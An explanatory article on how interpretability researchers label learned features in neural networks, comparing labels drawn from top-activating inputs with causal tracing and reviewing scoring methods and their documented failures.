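# Characterizing Learned Features by What Drives Them or by Their Top-Activating Inputs

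## What a feature is and what its label claims

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network computes its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. Much of this work uses features. A feature is a unit of the network's internal representation, either a single neuron or a direction that a separate algorithm has found, and it has a numerical value on every input. The value means little to a person on its own, so researchers give each feature a short label, such as "Polish surnames" or "harmful requests". They use these labels to explain what a model did, to monitor it, or to decide what to edit.

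Researchers usually label a feature by running a large body of text through the model, collecting the passages on which the feature takes its highest values, and looking for what they share. They can instead trace the feature's value back to the words, weights and earlier features that produced it. Neuroscientists can similarly record which stimuli change a neuron's firing (its receptive field) or trace the wiring that leads into it. The two approaches sometimes give different labels for the same feature.

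### From tokens to features

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, stress that neither part overwrites what came before. Both add to a running vector:

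state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Since every layer only adds, the state at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have written so far. (Real models also rescale the state along the way. For a fixed input, that mostly changes the size of the contributions.)

Neurons, the small units inside an MLP, are the obvious place to look for meaning. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the state and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. Some neurons respond to one recognizable thing, but many respond strongly to several things with no evident connection, a property researchers call polysemanticity.

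The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. A space of 1,000 dimensions fits only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but it fits far more that are nearly at right angles, and the overlap does little harm if only a few are in use at once. Each neuron then takes part in many directions. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis and point to work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

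A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the overlap. It is a small network that researchers train on the model's own internal states. An encoder turns each state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the state from that list. Training penalizes the error in the rebuilt state and also the total size of the numbers in the list, which pushes most of them to zero. Each position in the long list is a feature. (Some papers say "latent" instead.)

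Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed the transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. It has the same architecture, but it receives an MLP's input and has to reproduce the MLP's output. It can therefore replace the MLP, whereas a sparse autoencoder only redescribes a state. Two sparse-autoencoder features on either side of an MLP are connected through a great many nonlinear neurons, and the strength of the connection changes from input to input. The direct connection between any two transcoder features is instead given by a fixed number, the virtual weight. Transcoder features seem no harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 random features of each kind from their top-activating inputs, without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 sparse-autoencoder features.

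A neuron is part of the model, but a sparse autoencoder feature is a trained approximation that depends on the autoencoder's training data, so a set of these features is not a list of the model's true parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes autoencoders that generally had no good feature for refusing harmful requests when trained on ordinary pretraining data, but did when trained on chat data.

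Barez and colleagues define a feature by the concept that its activation both predicts and is causally relevant to. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use "feature" for any subspace of the network's representation and leave what that subspace means as an empirical question. This looser usage is safer for testing labels because it doesn't assume that a correct label exists.

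### How a feature gets its value

For both tools, in their basic form, the calculation is one line:

activation = ReLU(encoder vector · state + bias)

The encoder vector is a list of weights, one for each number in the state. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is large when the state points in the same direction as the encoder vector. The bias is a constant that works as a threshold when it is negative. ReLU replaces any negative total with zero, and its output is the activation. A feature "fires" when its activation is above zero.

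Each feature also has a decoder vector, which the tool multiplies by the feature's activation and adds to its output. So the encoder vector determines when the feature fires, and the decoder vector determines what it adds to the output. The formula doesn't require the two vectors to concern the same subject.

Because the state is a sum, a feature's activation can be traced to earlier contributions. An earlier feature with activation *a* and decoder vector *d* adds *a* × *d* to the state, and so contributes *a* × (*d* · *e*) to the total of a later feature with encoder vector *e*. The dot product is fixed after training, so only *a* depends on the input. Attention heads also add contributions from earlier tokens.

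*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds its method on this arithmetic. If the attention patterns and the rescaling are held at the values they take on a given input, a feature's value before the threshold is the sum of what flows into it. But the fixed virtual weights between features can mislead on their own. Ameisen and colleagues found large ones between features that are never active together. These are called interference weights, and they don't affect what the model does.

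### Three things a label might mean

The label "harm" on a feature could mean that the feature fires on text about harm, that the harm is what makes it fire, or that the feature, once active, pushes the model's output towards harm. These claims are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) give the example of sentiment, where a feature may predict the sentiment of a text, let a researcher steer it, or carry the model's own decision about it.

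Information can be present in a system without being used. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from human vision. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object, which suggests that much of the information goes unused in that task.

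An intervention can produce the predicted output through a route the model does not ordinarily use, so its success can support less than it seems to. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changed a model's answer as predicted, but did so by moving information from a component that nothing downstream used into another that is normally dormant.

*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes changing the input and measuring the neuron to find out what makes it fire. Researchers can learn what the neuron does by changing it and measuring the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) proposes scoring every description twice, once against the inputs that trigger the feature and once against the text a model writes while a researcher holds the feature at a high value.

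Labelling a feature by its top-activating inputs relies on a pattern that someone sees across a dataset, while labelling it by what drives it relies on the path by which the network computes the activation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* comes close to summing up this difference as correlation against causation. That isn't quite right, because a top-activating input does cause the high activation when the model processes it. The correlational step comes afterwards, when a reader goes from whole passages to a property they share. Any passage has many properties, such as topic, tense, grammatical person and punctuation, and a ranking by activation does not reveal which of them contributed to the activation.

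Tracing the path on a single input has its own weakness. Dunefsky and colleagues imagine finding that a feature for Polish surnames helped activate a later feature. One trace can't show whether English surnames would activate the later feature just as well, or whether the Polish-surname feature is active on some inputs where the later feature is not.

### Four tests of a label

For a label that names what a feature responds to, validity comes down to four conditions:

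- The feature fires only on inputs that fit the label.
- It fires on all the inputs that fit.
- It fires because of the property in the label, and not because of something that tends to accompany it.
- It goes on doing so on new kinds of input.

Real features meet these four conditions to a degree, and a label can do well on one and badly on another. None of the conditions covers how the feature affects the output.

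In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, fire on all the inputs that fit their labels and only on those inputs. GPT-4 had written the labels, which were among its highest-scoring ones. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the inputs that fit its label, and only half of the inputs it fired on fit the label. The neuron for "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday and on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but not on one about Thursday.

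Many sparse-autoencoder features do better than those neurons, but a list of top inputs doesn't show which ones don't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to each feature's activating examples, then measured the share on which the feature fired, which they call its sensitivity. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. In their illustration, a feature's top inputs may all be harmful requests, yet the feature may still miss most of the harmful requests that a monitor needs to catch.

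The "because" condition is harder to check by eye, since the token on which a feature fires may not be the token that made it fire. Attention heads may have moved the decisive information from earlier in the text. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) shows a feature that fires on references to things the text has already mentioned. A display of activations highlights the later reference, but the earlier mention is part of the cause.

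*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) notes that the training objective of a sparse autoencoder, which rewards accurate reconstruction, carries no explicit guarantee about how features behave outside the training distribution. Even new combinations of familiar concepts may cause failures. In a toy experiment in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), the training inputs paired concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3. Even an autoencoder whose training had included the correct answers failed to reconstruct an input that combined concepts 1 and 3.

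Published scores test only part of what a label claims. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) rates a label on four measures. Clarity is high if the feature activates more on text that a language model writes to fit the label than on ordinary text. Responsiveness compares activations on natural text that expresses the concept with activations on natural text that doesn't, and purity falls when unrelated text also produces high activations. Faithfulness is about whether turning the feature up or down can make the model produce more of the concept. A label could score well on all four even if the property it names merely tends to occur alongside the one that makes the feature fire.

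### An invented example

Take a feature with four upstream features, A, B, C and D, each either on (1) or off (0):

activation = ReLU(0.2A + 1.0B + 1.5C − 2.0D − 0.5)

A is on when the text describes harm, and B is on when the text is second-person fiction, such as a text adventure ("you open the door"). C and D can stand for anything, as long as D is on whenever C is.

| Input | Features on | Total before ReLU | Activation |
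|---|---|---|---|
| Violent scene in a text adventure | A, B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Peaceful scene in a text adventure | B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| News report of an assault | A | −0.3 | 0 |
| Text with C, and therefore D | C, D | −1.0 | 0 |

A reader who collects the top-activating inputs finds a page of violent text adventures, all with an activation of 0.7. Harm is the most noticeable thing they share, so the reader labels the feature "harm". A reader who ignores the data and picks the largest positive weight names the feature after C. But whenever C is present, D is too, and together they subtract 0.5 from the total, so C never makes the feature fire.

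Removing one ingredient at a time gives a better answer. Removing the harm from a violent text adventure lowers the activation from 0.7 to 0.5. Keeping the harm but rewriting the scene so that it is no longer second-person fiction lowers the activation to zero. The second-person fiction (B) therefore drives the feature, and the harm (A) adds a little to the activation when B is present.

The label "harm" therefore fails on "only" (the peaceful scene), on "all" (the news report) and on "because". A reader whose dataset contained only text adventures and harmless news might never discover the failure on "all", since every harmful passage would also be second-person fiction.

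"Second-person fiction" is a much better label. The feature never fires without B, but its activation is exactly zero on a peaceful text adventure that also contains C. The label is also only as reliable as the link between C and D. If that link is an accident of the texts collected so far, a new kind of input could switch on C without D. The feature would then fire at 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, higher than on any input in the table, even if the input contained neither harm nor second-person fiction.

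## How labels are made from top-activating inputs and scored

A sparse autoencoder can have hundreds of thousands of features, far more than people could label by hand, so researchers have a language model do it. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method at OpenAI. GPT-4 received the text on which a neuron of GPT-2 XL fired most strongly and wrote a short description of the neuron. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from that description alone, and the description was scored by how closely the predictions matched the true activations.

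Most neurons scored badly. The Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* gives an average of 0.147 for layer 10, where 1 would be a perfect match. OpenAI counted over 1,000 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, but called most of them "not very interesting". Bills and colleagues also searched layer 10 for directions that would score well, and those averaged 0.718. Part of that increase is expected because the search selected for the score. Still, it fits the idea that single neurons are often the wrong unit to label, and much of the later work labels sparse-autoencoder features instead.

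### The pipeline

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe an open-source version of the method that many researchers now use. It goes like this:

1. Run text through the model and record every feature's activation at every token. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens, in stretches of 256.
2. Pick passages on which the feature fires. They took 40 per feature, each 32 tokens long. In the simplest version of the method, these are the passages with the highest activations.
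3. Mark the tokens on which the feature fires, for instance with double angle brackets, and list their activations.
4. Show the marked passages to a language model (here Llama 3.1 70B) and ask what they have in common. The answer becomes the label.
5. Score the label by testing whether a language model can use it to predict where the feature fires in other passages.

Each step can lose information. In a set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 9B, with 131,000 features per layer, an average of 15% of the features never fired on the 10 million tokens, so there was nothing to label them from. With stretches of 1,024 tokens, the figure was 5%. A 32-token passage leaves out any earlier text that the feature depends on. The prompt also lets the labelling model leave out uninformative examples. That keeps labels short, but a passage that doesn't fit the pattern may be the best evidence that the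 label is wrong.

### Later refinements

The quality of a label depends on which passages it is made from. Paulo and colleagues compared labels made from the top examples, from random examples, and from examples spread evenly over the ten deciles of activation strength. Labels from the top examples were concise and described those examples accurately, but missed much of what the feature did at lower activations. Labels from the even spread were sometimes so broad that they meant little. On average, labels from random or evenly spread examples scored better than labels from the top examples, although labels from the top examples were better for ruling out passages on which the feature didn't fire. A test that used only the strongest passages would have hidden the advantage of wider sampling, and Paulo and colleagues complain that evaluations often use only those passages.

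Other refinements give the labelling model different information. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a method adopted by Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. The labelling model is given the output tokens that the feature promotes most and the tokens that come immediately after the feature's peaks. For one feature, the token after the peak was always "8" in the examples. The older method had labelled this feature "citation numbers", and the new method labelled it "say 8". Lin concedes that the new method may miss subtle patterns in longer texts because it relies on lists of single tokens.

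Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on existing Neuronpedia labels to write a label directly from a feature's vector, without using passages at labelling time. On features outside the training set, the best of these models got an average simulation score of about 46 out of 100, against 43 for Neuronpedia's own labels. The new labels are about as good as the old ones, but the models still depend on the old pipeline for their training data.

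Labels can also come from Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which has a component that translates a model's internal state into a paragraph of text. Anthropic trained the tool on whole states, but Neuronpedia has tried giving it a single feature's vector, an approach Neuronpedia calls "super unscientific". A more careful 2026 experiment, *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, cut each top-activating passage off at the token where the feature peaked, translated the model's state at that token into text, and had a language model summarize these translations into a label. The labels did poorly, as described below.

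### What the method has going for it

The obvious advantage is low cost. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling a million features at $200. EleutherAI, the research group behind their software, calculated in July 2024 that GPT-4o mini could write a million labels for $160 and run one of the cheaper tests on them for $125. Scoring them by simulation, the original method, would have cost $4,700.

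The method also needs only activations, so it works the same way for a neuron, a sparse-autoencoder feature or a transcoder feature. A researcher doesn't have to know how the network computes any of them. Each label is based on real passages that activated the feature.

Machine-written labels score about as well as human-written ones on the usual measures, though EleutherAI's comparison was small, with one person labelling 35 features. But people find many faults when they check machine-written labels one by one. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, researchers checked the labels from EleutherAI's pipeline for the first 50 features of a Gemma 2 autoencoder and judged that 38% failed. Some were too broad or too narrow, some were false, and some described the input when the feature was really about the output.

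### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

EleutherAI gives an example of a feature that is easy to mislabel. The feature fires on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a language model labels it "the word 'stop'", which is too broad.

In simulation scoring, a language model reads the label and predicts the activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. In this invented case, each word is one token:

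| | Please | don't | stop | at | the | bus | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from the label | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The correlation is 0.65. The same label would score 1 on the sentence "Please don't stop at the corner". Most of the top-activating passages for this feature would look like that second sentence, so a test that relies on them will score overly broad labels too highly.

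In detection, a language model judge reads the label and a passage and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in the passage, rather than predicting its activation token by token. Suppose the feature fires on five of ten passages. If the other five are random text without the word "stop", the judge gets all ten right and the label scores 1.0. If the other five are all about bus stops, the judge answers yes every time and the score falls to 0.5, which is what guessing would give.

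The feature and the label are the same in both cases, so the choice of negative examples can determine the result. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) therefore look for sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. They report that existing labels tend to be too broad, and that these sentences reveal the problem more effectively. They also break the label into structured components and revise it over several rounds.

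Fuzzing tests whether the label picks out the right tokens. The judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marking is correct. The label "a refusal or a prohibition" would do well on detection against random text. But if five passages had "stop" marked and five had "don't" marked instead, a judge using that label couldn't tell which were right and would score about 0.5. With the label "the word 'stop'", the judge would get all ten right. Fuzzing can therefore reward a label that has the right token but the wrong context, and detection can do the reverse. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both.

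The scores agree only partly. Across 600 features, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with fuzzing scores and 0.44 with detection scores. The judge's errors also affect the scores. In EleutherAI's early fuzzing tests, the judge did very badly on the wrongly marked examples, even though the researchers had picked the wrong tokens at random.

### The four FADE scores

Puri and colleagues argue that a single score leaves out too much, so FADE has four. Two of them, clarity and responsiveness, use the same formula, which compares every possible pair of one text that fits the label and one that doesn't. If *p* is the share of pairs in which the fitting text has the higher activation, the score is |2*p* − 1|, so a feature whose activations don't distinguish the two groups gets 0. Clarity uses fitting texts written by a language model, while responsiveness uses only natural texts and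 leaves out any that fit only partly.

Purity uses the same natural texts but ranks them by activation. For each text that fits the label, it calculates the share of texts up to that point in the ranking that fit, then averages these shares. Faithfulness compares what the model writes when the feature is set to zero with what it writes when the feature is at its most effective setting.

| Score | Invented data | Calculation |
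|---|---|---|
| Clarity | The fitting texts have activations of 6 and 1, ordinary texts 3 and 0.5 | Fitting text is higher in 3 of 4 pairs: 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5 |
| Responsiveness | Of 100 natural texts, two fit, and they rank third and fourth | Each outranks 96 of the 98 others: 2 × 0.98 − 1 = 0.96 |
| Purity | The same 100 texts | Average of 1/3 and 2/4 = 0.42 |
| Faithfulness | 10% of continuations express the concept with the feature at zero, 28% at the best setting | (0.28 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.20 |

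In this example, responsiveness is high (0.96) but purity is much lower. The feature activates more strongly on texts that fit the label than on nearly all others, but the two texts that activate it most are about something else, which a researcher who saw only the responsiveness score would miss.

Clarity detects another kind of error. Puri and colleagues show a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is labeled "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because the natural text that activates the feature contains the word "belt". But a model that writes new sentences about belts will mostly write about clothing, which won't activate the feature, so clarity is low.

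For a set of sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, labels from top-activating text averaged 0.57 on clarity, 0.78 on responsiveness, 0.69 on purity and 0.17 on faithfulness. Labels for an autoencoder with four times as many features scored lower on all four, perhaps because its features were more specific and harder to put into words. Puri and colleagues also evaluated existing labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The 10% with the best simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the average, and their purity was worse.

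A label's score depends on its form as well as on what it describes. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) writes labels in a structured language instead of free text and scores them with the same four measures.

### Scoring a feature without a label

A low score could mean that the feature has no clear pattern, or that the labelling model failed to describe it. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, ICLR 2026) proposes leaving the label out. In its main test, a reader sees five passages, four of which the feature fires on, and has to find the fifth. If the reader finds it in eight rounds out of ten, the feature scores 0.8, compared with 0.2 for guessing.

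Paulo and Belrose did the test themselves on 105 features of a small language model and averaged 64%. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features correlated with theirs at 0.83, so a language model can plausibly stand in for the human reader. They also propose a version that takes less compute and needs no large language model. It measures whether the activating passages lie closer to each other than to other passages in a small model's text-embedding space. Its scores correlated with the human scores about as well as a language model's intruder scores did.

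This approach measures whether a pattern exists but doesn't identify it, so it can't replace labels for anyone who wants to monitor a model. It does help show whether a feature's weak activations mean the same as its strong ones, which matters for labels. In a variant of the test, the feature fired on all five passages, four from its top decile and one from its bottom decile. Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time. If most features stood for one thing that was either present or absent, strong and weak examples would look alike, and the figure should have been close to 20%.

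### Labels from the top five examples

The 2026 experiment with natural language autoencoders tested this problem directly, using 40 random features from one layer of Gemma 3 27B. It ranked each feature's activating passages and used the top five to make labels, by the standard method and by two versions of the new one. It then tested the labels on passages six to fifteen, along with passages that activated other features.

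Detection and fuzzing scores were close to chance for all three methods. A third test compared the labels and passages by meaning, and about 40% of the labels were closer to the passages on which the feature did not fire. One feature's top three passages were about Redbubble, a website that sells printed goods, and the standard method produced a label about Redbubble. The fourth passage looked like the FAQ of a honey shop, the seventh was a software release note, and the eighth was an article about an Indian bandit.

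The author attributes the near-chance result to how the examples were split, since labels made from only the strongest examples are known to miss weaker activations. The split can't fully explain the result, because in a much larger test, described below, labels from up to 15 top examples reached about 0.90 on passages of varying strength. The result may reflect this particular layer, the small number of examples or a fault in the scoring. The author acknowledges that the tests may be broken, and there was no set of features with known good labels to check them against. The Redbubble feature is more convincing than the averages, because its eighth-strongest passage clearly has nothing to do with its label.

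### One label for many features

A label can be true of a feature and still fail to distinguish it from other features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand for an earlier project on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The researchers had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. They had given the label "plural nouns" to 101 features in 18 different places in the two models.

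A detection score can't show whether a label also fits other features. If the feature fires on plural nouns, the label "plural nouns" will score well even if many other features also fire on them. McCann proposes a discrimination score. The judge sees one text on which only the feature in question fires and one on which only a similar feature fires, and uses the label to tell which is which. If the judge gets 12 of 16 such pairs right, the label scores 0.75. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5. McCann hasn't yet run this test with a language model as judge.

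The 82.1% probably overstates how common the problem is in general. Most of the popular labels in this collection concern singular and plural nouns or the verbs that go with them, so the features came from a narrow area. A network may also carry the same information through several layers, in which case a shared label is correct. But the labels did omit some real differences. The original researchers noted that various "plural nouns" features fire in algebra, in scientific writing or in several languages. A reader told that "the plural-noun feature" drove a model's answer would therefore not know which feature was meant.

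### Good scores from random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the scores would differ if the network had learned nothing. They trained sparse autoencoders on several Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. As a control, they gave a trained model inputs in which every token had a new random vector each time it appeared, so that no feature could respond consistently to any token.

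They sampled 100 features per autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in smaller models, which fits an earlier finding that the scores separated the two in a one-layer transformer.

The labels on the random networks may be correct. A random network still passes on information about which token it received, so a feature can fire reliably on one word, and a label that names the word scores high because it is accurate. Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. Features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in trained networks responded to more tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented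 something more abstract. A high score is therefore evidence that the label predicts the activations, but not that the network learned the concept.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known vectors. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers, the sum of about 20 vectors from a fixed set of 3,200, some of which appeared far more often than others. The four types of autoencoder trained on this data all accounted for about 71% of its variation, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true vectors, almost all from among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every vector was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, and another type recovered 3 out of 3,200. How many vectors an autoencoder recovers therefore depends heavily on its design, and good reconstruction doesn't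 guarantee the right features.

Their second test, on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, compared normal autoencoders with versions in which some of the vectors had to stay at or near their random starting values. GPT-4o mini wrote a label for each of 200 features from up to 15 top-activating passages, then used the label to classify 50 passages on which the feature fired and 50 on which it didn't. Fully trained autoencoders averaged 0.90, and the constrained ones reached 0.87.

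This is less of a problem for labels than it sounds, because the version that came so close had the mildest constraint. Its decoder vectors could move as long as their cosine similarity to their starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. That leaves considerable room to learn, since such a vector can have a new component up to 0.6 times its total length. The encoder was also free to learn, and it determines when a feature fires, which is what these labels describe. When Korznikov and colleagues instead froze the encoder at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

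The test was also easy, since the 50 negative passages were random text and even a broad label can do well against random text. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a case against using them. They suggest that any new design should beat the constrained versions by a clear margin. Margins of a few hundredths may not mean much. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the most widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders and found that two were unfit for use and that the others gave noisier results than researchers had assumed when repeated on the same autoencoder.

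## Where top-activating inputs give the wrong label

A labelling model can interpret its examples correctly and still write a wrong label, because the examples leave something out. Sometimes more varied examples would correct the label. In other cases, the whole dataset fits the wrong label just as well as the right one, and a researcher has to change an input to find out which is right.

### Only the strongest activations

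Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the inputs that researchers use to label it. They set one neuron at a time to zero in ResNet-50, an image classifier, and tested it on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. For each image *x*, they recorded the changes in accuracy and loss (a measure of error), each as a fraction of the total over all images. The neuron's impact on the image, *I*(*x*), is the average of the two fractions and is positive if the neuron helped.

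Now rank the images from the highest activation to the lowest. The top impact of the first fraction β of the ranking is:

TI(β) = sum of |*I*(*x*)| over the top β of the images / sum of |*I*(*x*)| over all images

If every image mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β. These are the averages over all the neurons:

| Images from the top of the ranking | Share of all images (β) | Share of the impact |
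|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77% |

Two well-known labelling methods for image models use a neuron's top 15 and top 100 images, respectively. Each of the top 15 matters about nine times as much as an average image, but together they account for very little of what the neuron does. One neuron's strongest images show snow and skiing, but many of its weaker activations come from dogs and similar animals, which the older methods missed.

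The figures would probably be less extreme for sparse-autoencoder features. A ResNet-50 neuron usually has some positive activation on most images, so setting it to zero has some effect on almost every image. A sparse-autoencoder feature is already at zero on most inputs, so setting it to zero there has no effect.

To fix this, Oikarinen and Weng write the label as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, such as *w*₁ × snow + *w*₂ × dog, and fit the weights to the whole range of activations. For neurons near the end of ResNet-50, predictions from these labels had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true activations, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. A correlation of 0.38 is still low, and they suspect that many neurons have no simple description.

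For language models, the usual fix is the wider sampling described earlier. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes giving the labelling model up to ten top passages plus five from each quarter of the feature's nonzero activations. Better examples correct the label as long as someone can describe in words what the feature does at lower activations.

### A different corpus, a different label

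In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the meaning of single neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences depended on the dataset. Those from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date, and those from novels described characters pulling things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Someone who saw only one of these lists would have labeled the neuron confidently.

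Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated this with 25 neurons and four corpora. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets but in only 14% of the random ones. Most patterns were specific to one corpus, and the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four. Randomly chosen directionsShowed patterns in 82% of their top-activating sets, about the same as neurons. A clear theme among the top inputs is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that direction for anything.

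The explanation is largely geometric. BERT turns each sentence into a point in a space, and the four corpora occupy different parts of it. A direction picks out the sentences at the far edge of each corpus, and those from the Quora questions are unrelated to those from the novels. Nearby points tend to be similar sentences, so the sentences at an edge seem to share a theme. The annotators also contributed, since some found patterns far more readily than others.

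Some directions did keep a meaning across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into fifths by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more common or steadily less common from one fifth to the next. This was true of 23–30% of neuron–word pairs in any single corpus, and of 1.9% in all four. The 1.9% is far more than chance would produce, but most of the trends in one corpus were absent from at least one other.

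The obvious fix is to use a mixed corpus. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, which contains many kinds of text, and confirmed that each set of top prompts came from at least two of them. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly in only one kind of text. Mixing can also hide the problem. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations from two corpora, the ranges didn't overlap in 62% of cases. In those cases, one corpus would supply the whole top ten of a combined ranking. Ranking each corpus separately avoids this.

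This is a sampling problem. Using more corpora reduces it but can't remove it, because the choice of dataset "defines the potential concepts that can be extracted" (*DUNE*, 2026). A label based on today's text may fail on a kind of input that nobody has collected yet.

### Phrases that accompany reasoning

When language models reason step by step, they often use stock phrases, such as "First, I need to" or "Wait". A feature that fires on this text might respond to the reasoning or just to the phrases. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tried to find out which.

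They chose their features by comparing text that contains worked-out reasoning with ordinary web text. For each feature they calculated Cohen's *d*, the difference between its average activations on the two kinds of text divided by the typical spread within each kind. They kept the 100 features with the largest *d* for each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset. This comparison is better evidence than a list of top-activating inputs, because it includes text on which a reasoning feature should not fire. But the two kinds of text also differ in vocabulary, so the comparison can't establish whether a feature responds to the reasoning or to the words.

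Ma and colleagues first tested the features with token injection. They found the tokens on which each feature had its highest average activation, inserted a few into ordinary text, and measured how much the feature's activation rose. They tried several ways of inserting the tokens and counted the strongest effect. In their 14 main combinations, 45–90% of the features responded.

That range overstates the result because it includes effects as small as *d* = 0.2 and counts the best of several attempts. Large effects, with *d* of at least 0.8, occurred in 23% to 66% of features, which is still a lot for features that had seemed to be about reasoning.

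The second test covered features that hadn't responded to the inserted tokens. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what pattern a feature responded to and wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- Text with the pattern but no reasoning. It counted if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the original reasoning passages.
- Paraphrases of the reasoning passages that had activated the feature most. They counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

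The search lasted up to ten rounds per feature. Ma and colleagues tested 248 features this way and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. One feature fired on a passage about sharing candies that began "First, I should consider the division itself", and on advice about checking car tires in the same style ("First, I need to determine if..."). It didn't fire on a paraphrase of the candy passage that began "Analyzing the task involves splitting 17 candies between 2 kids".

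The paraphrases are the more convincing half of the evidence, since working out which tire looks low is arguably reasoning too. The zero is hard to interpret on its own, because a language model with ten rounds to find the right wording might find counterexamples to almost any label. Running the same search on features with undisputed labels would show how often this happens. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning may be spread over many features, which a test of single features would miss.

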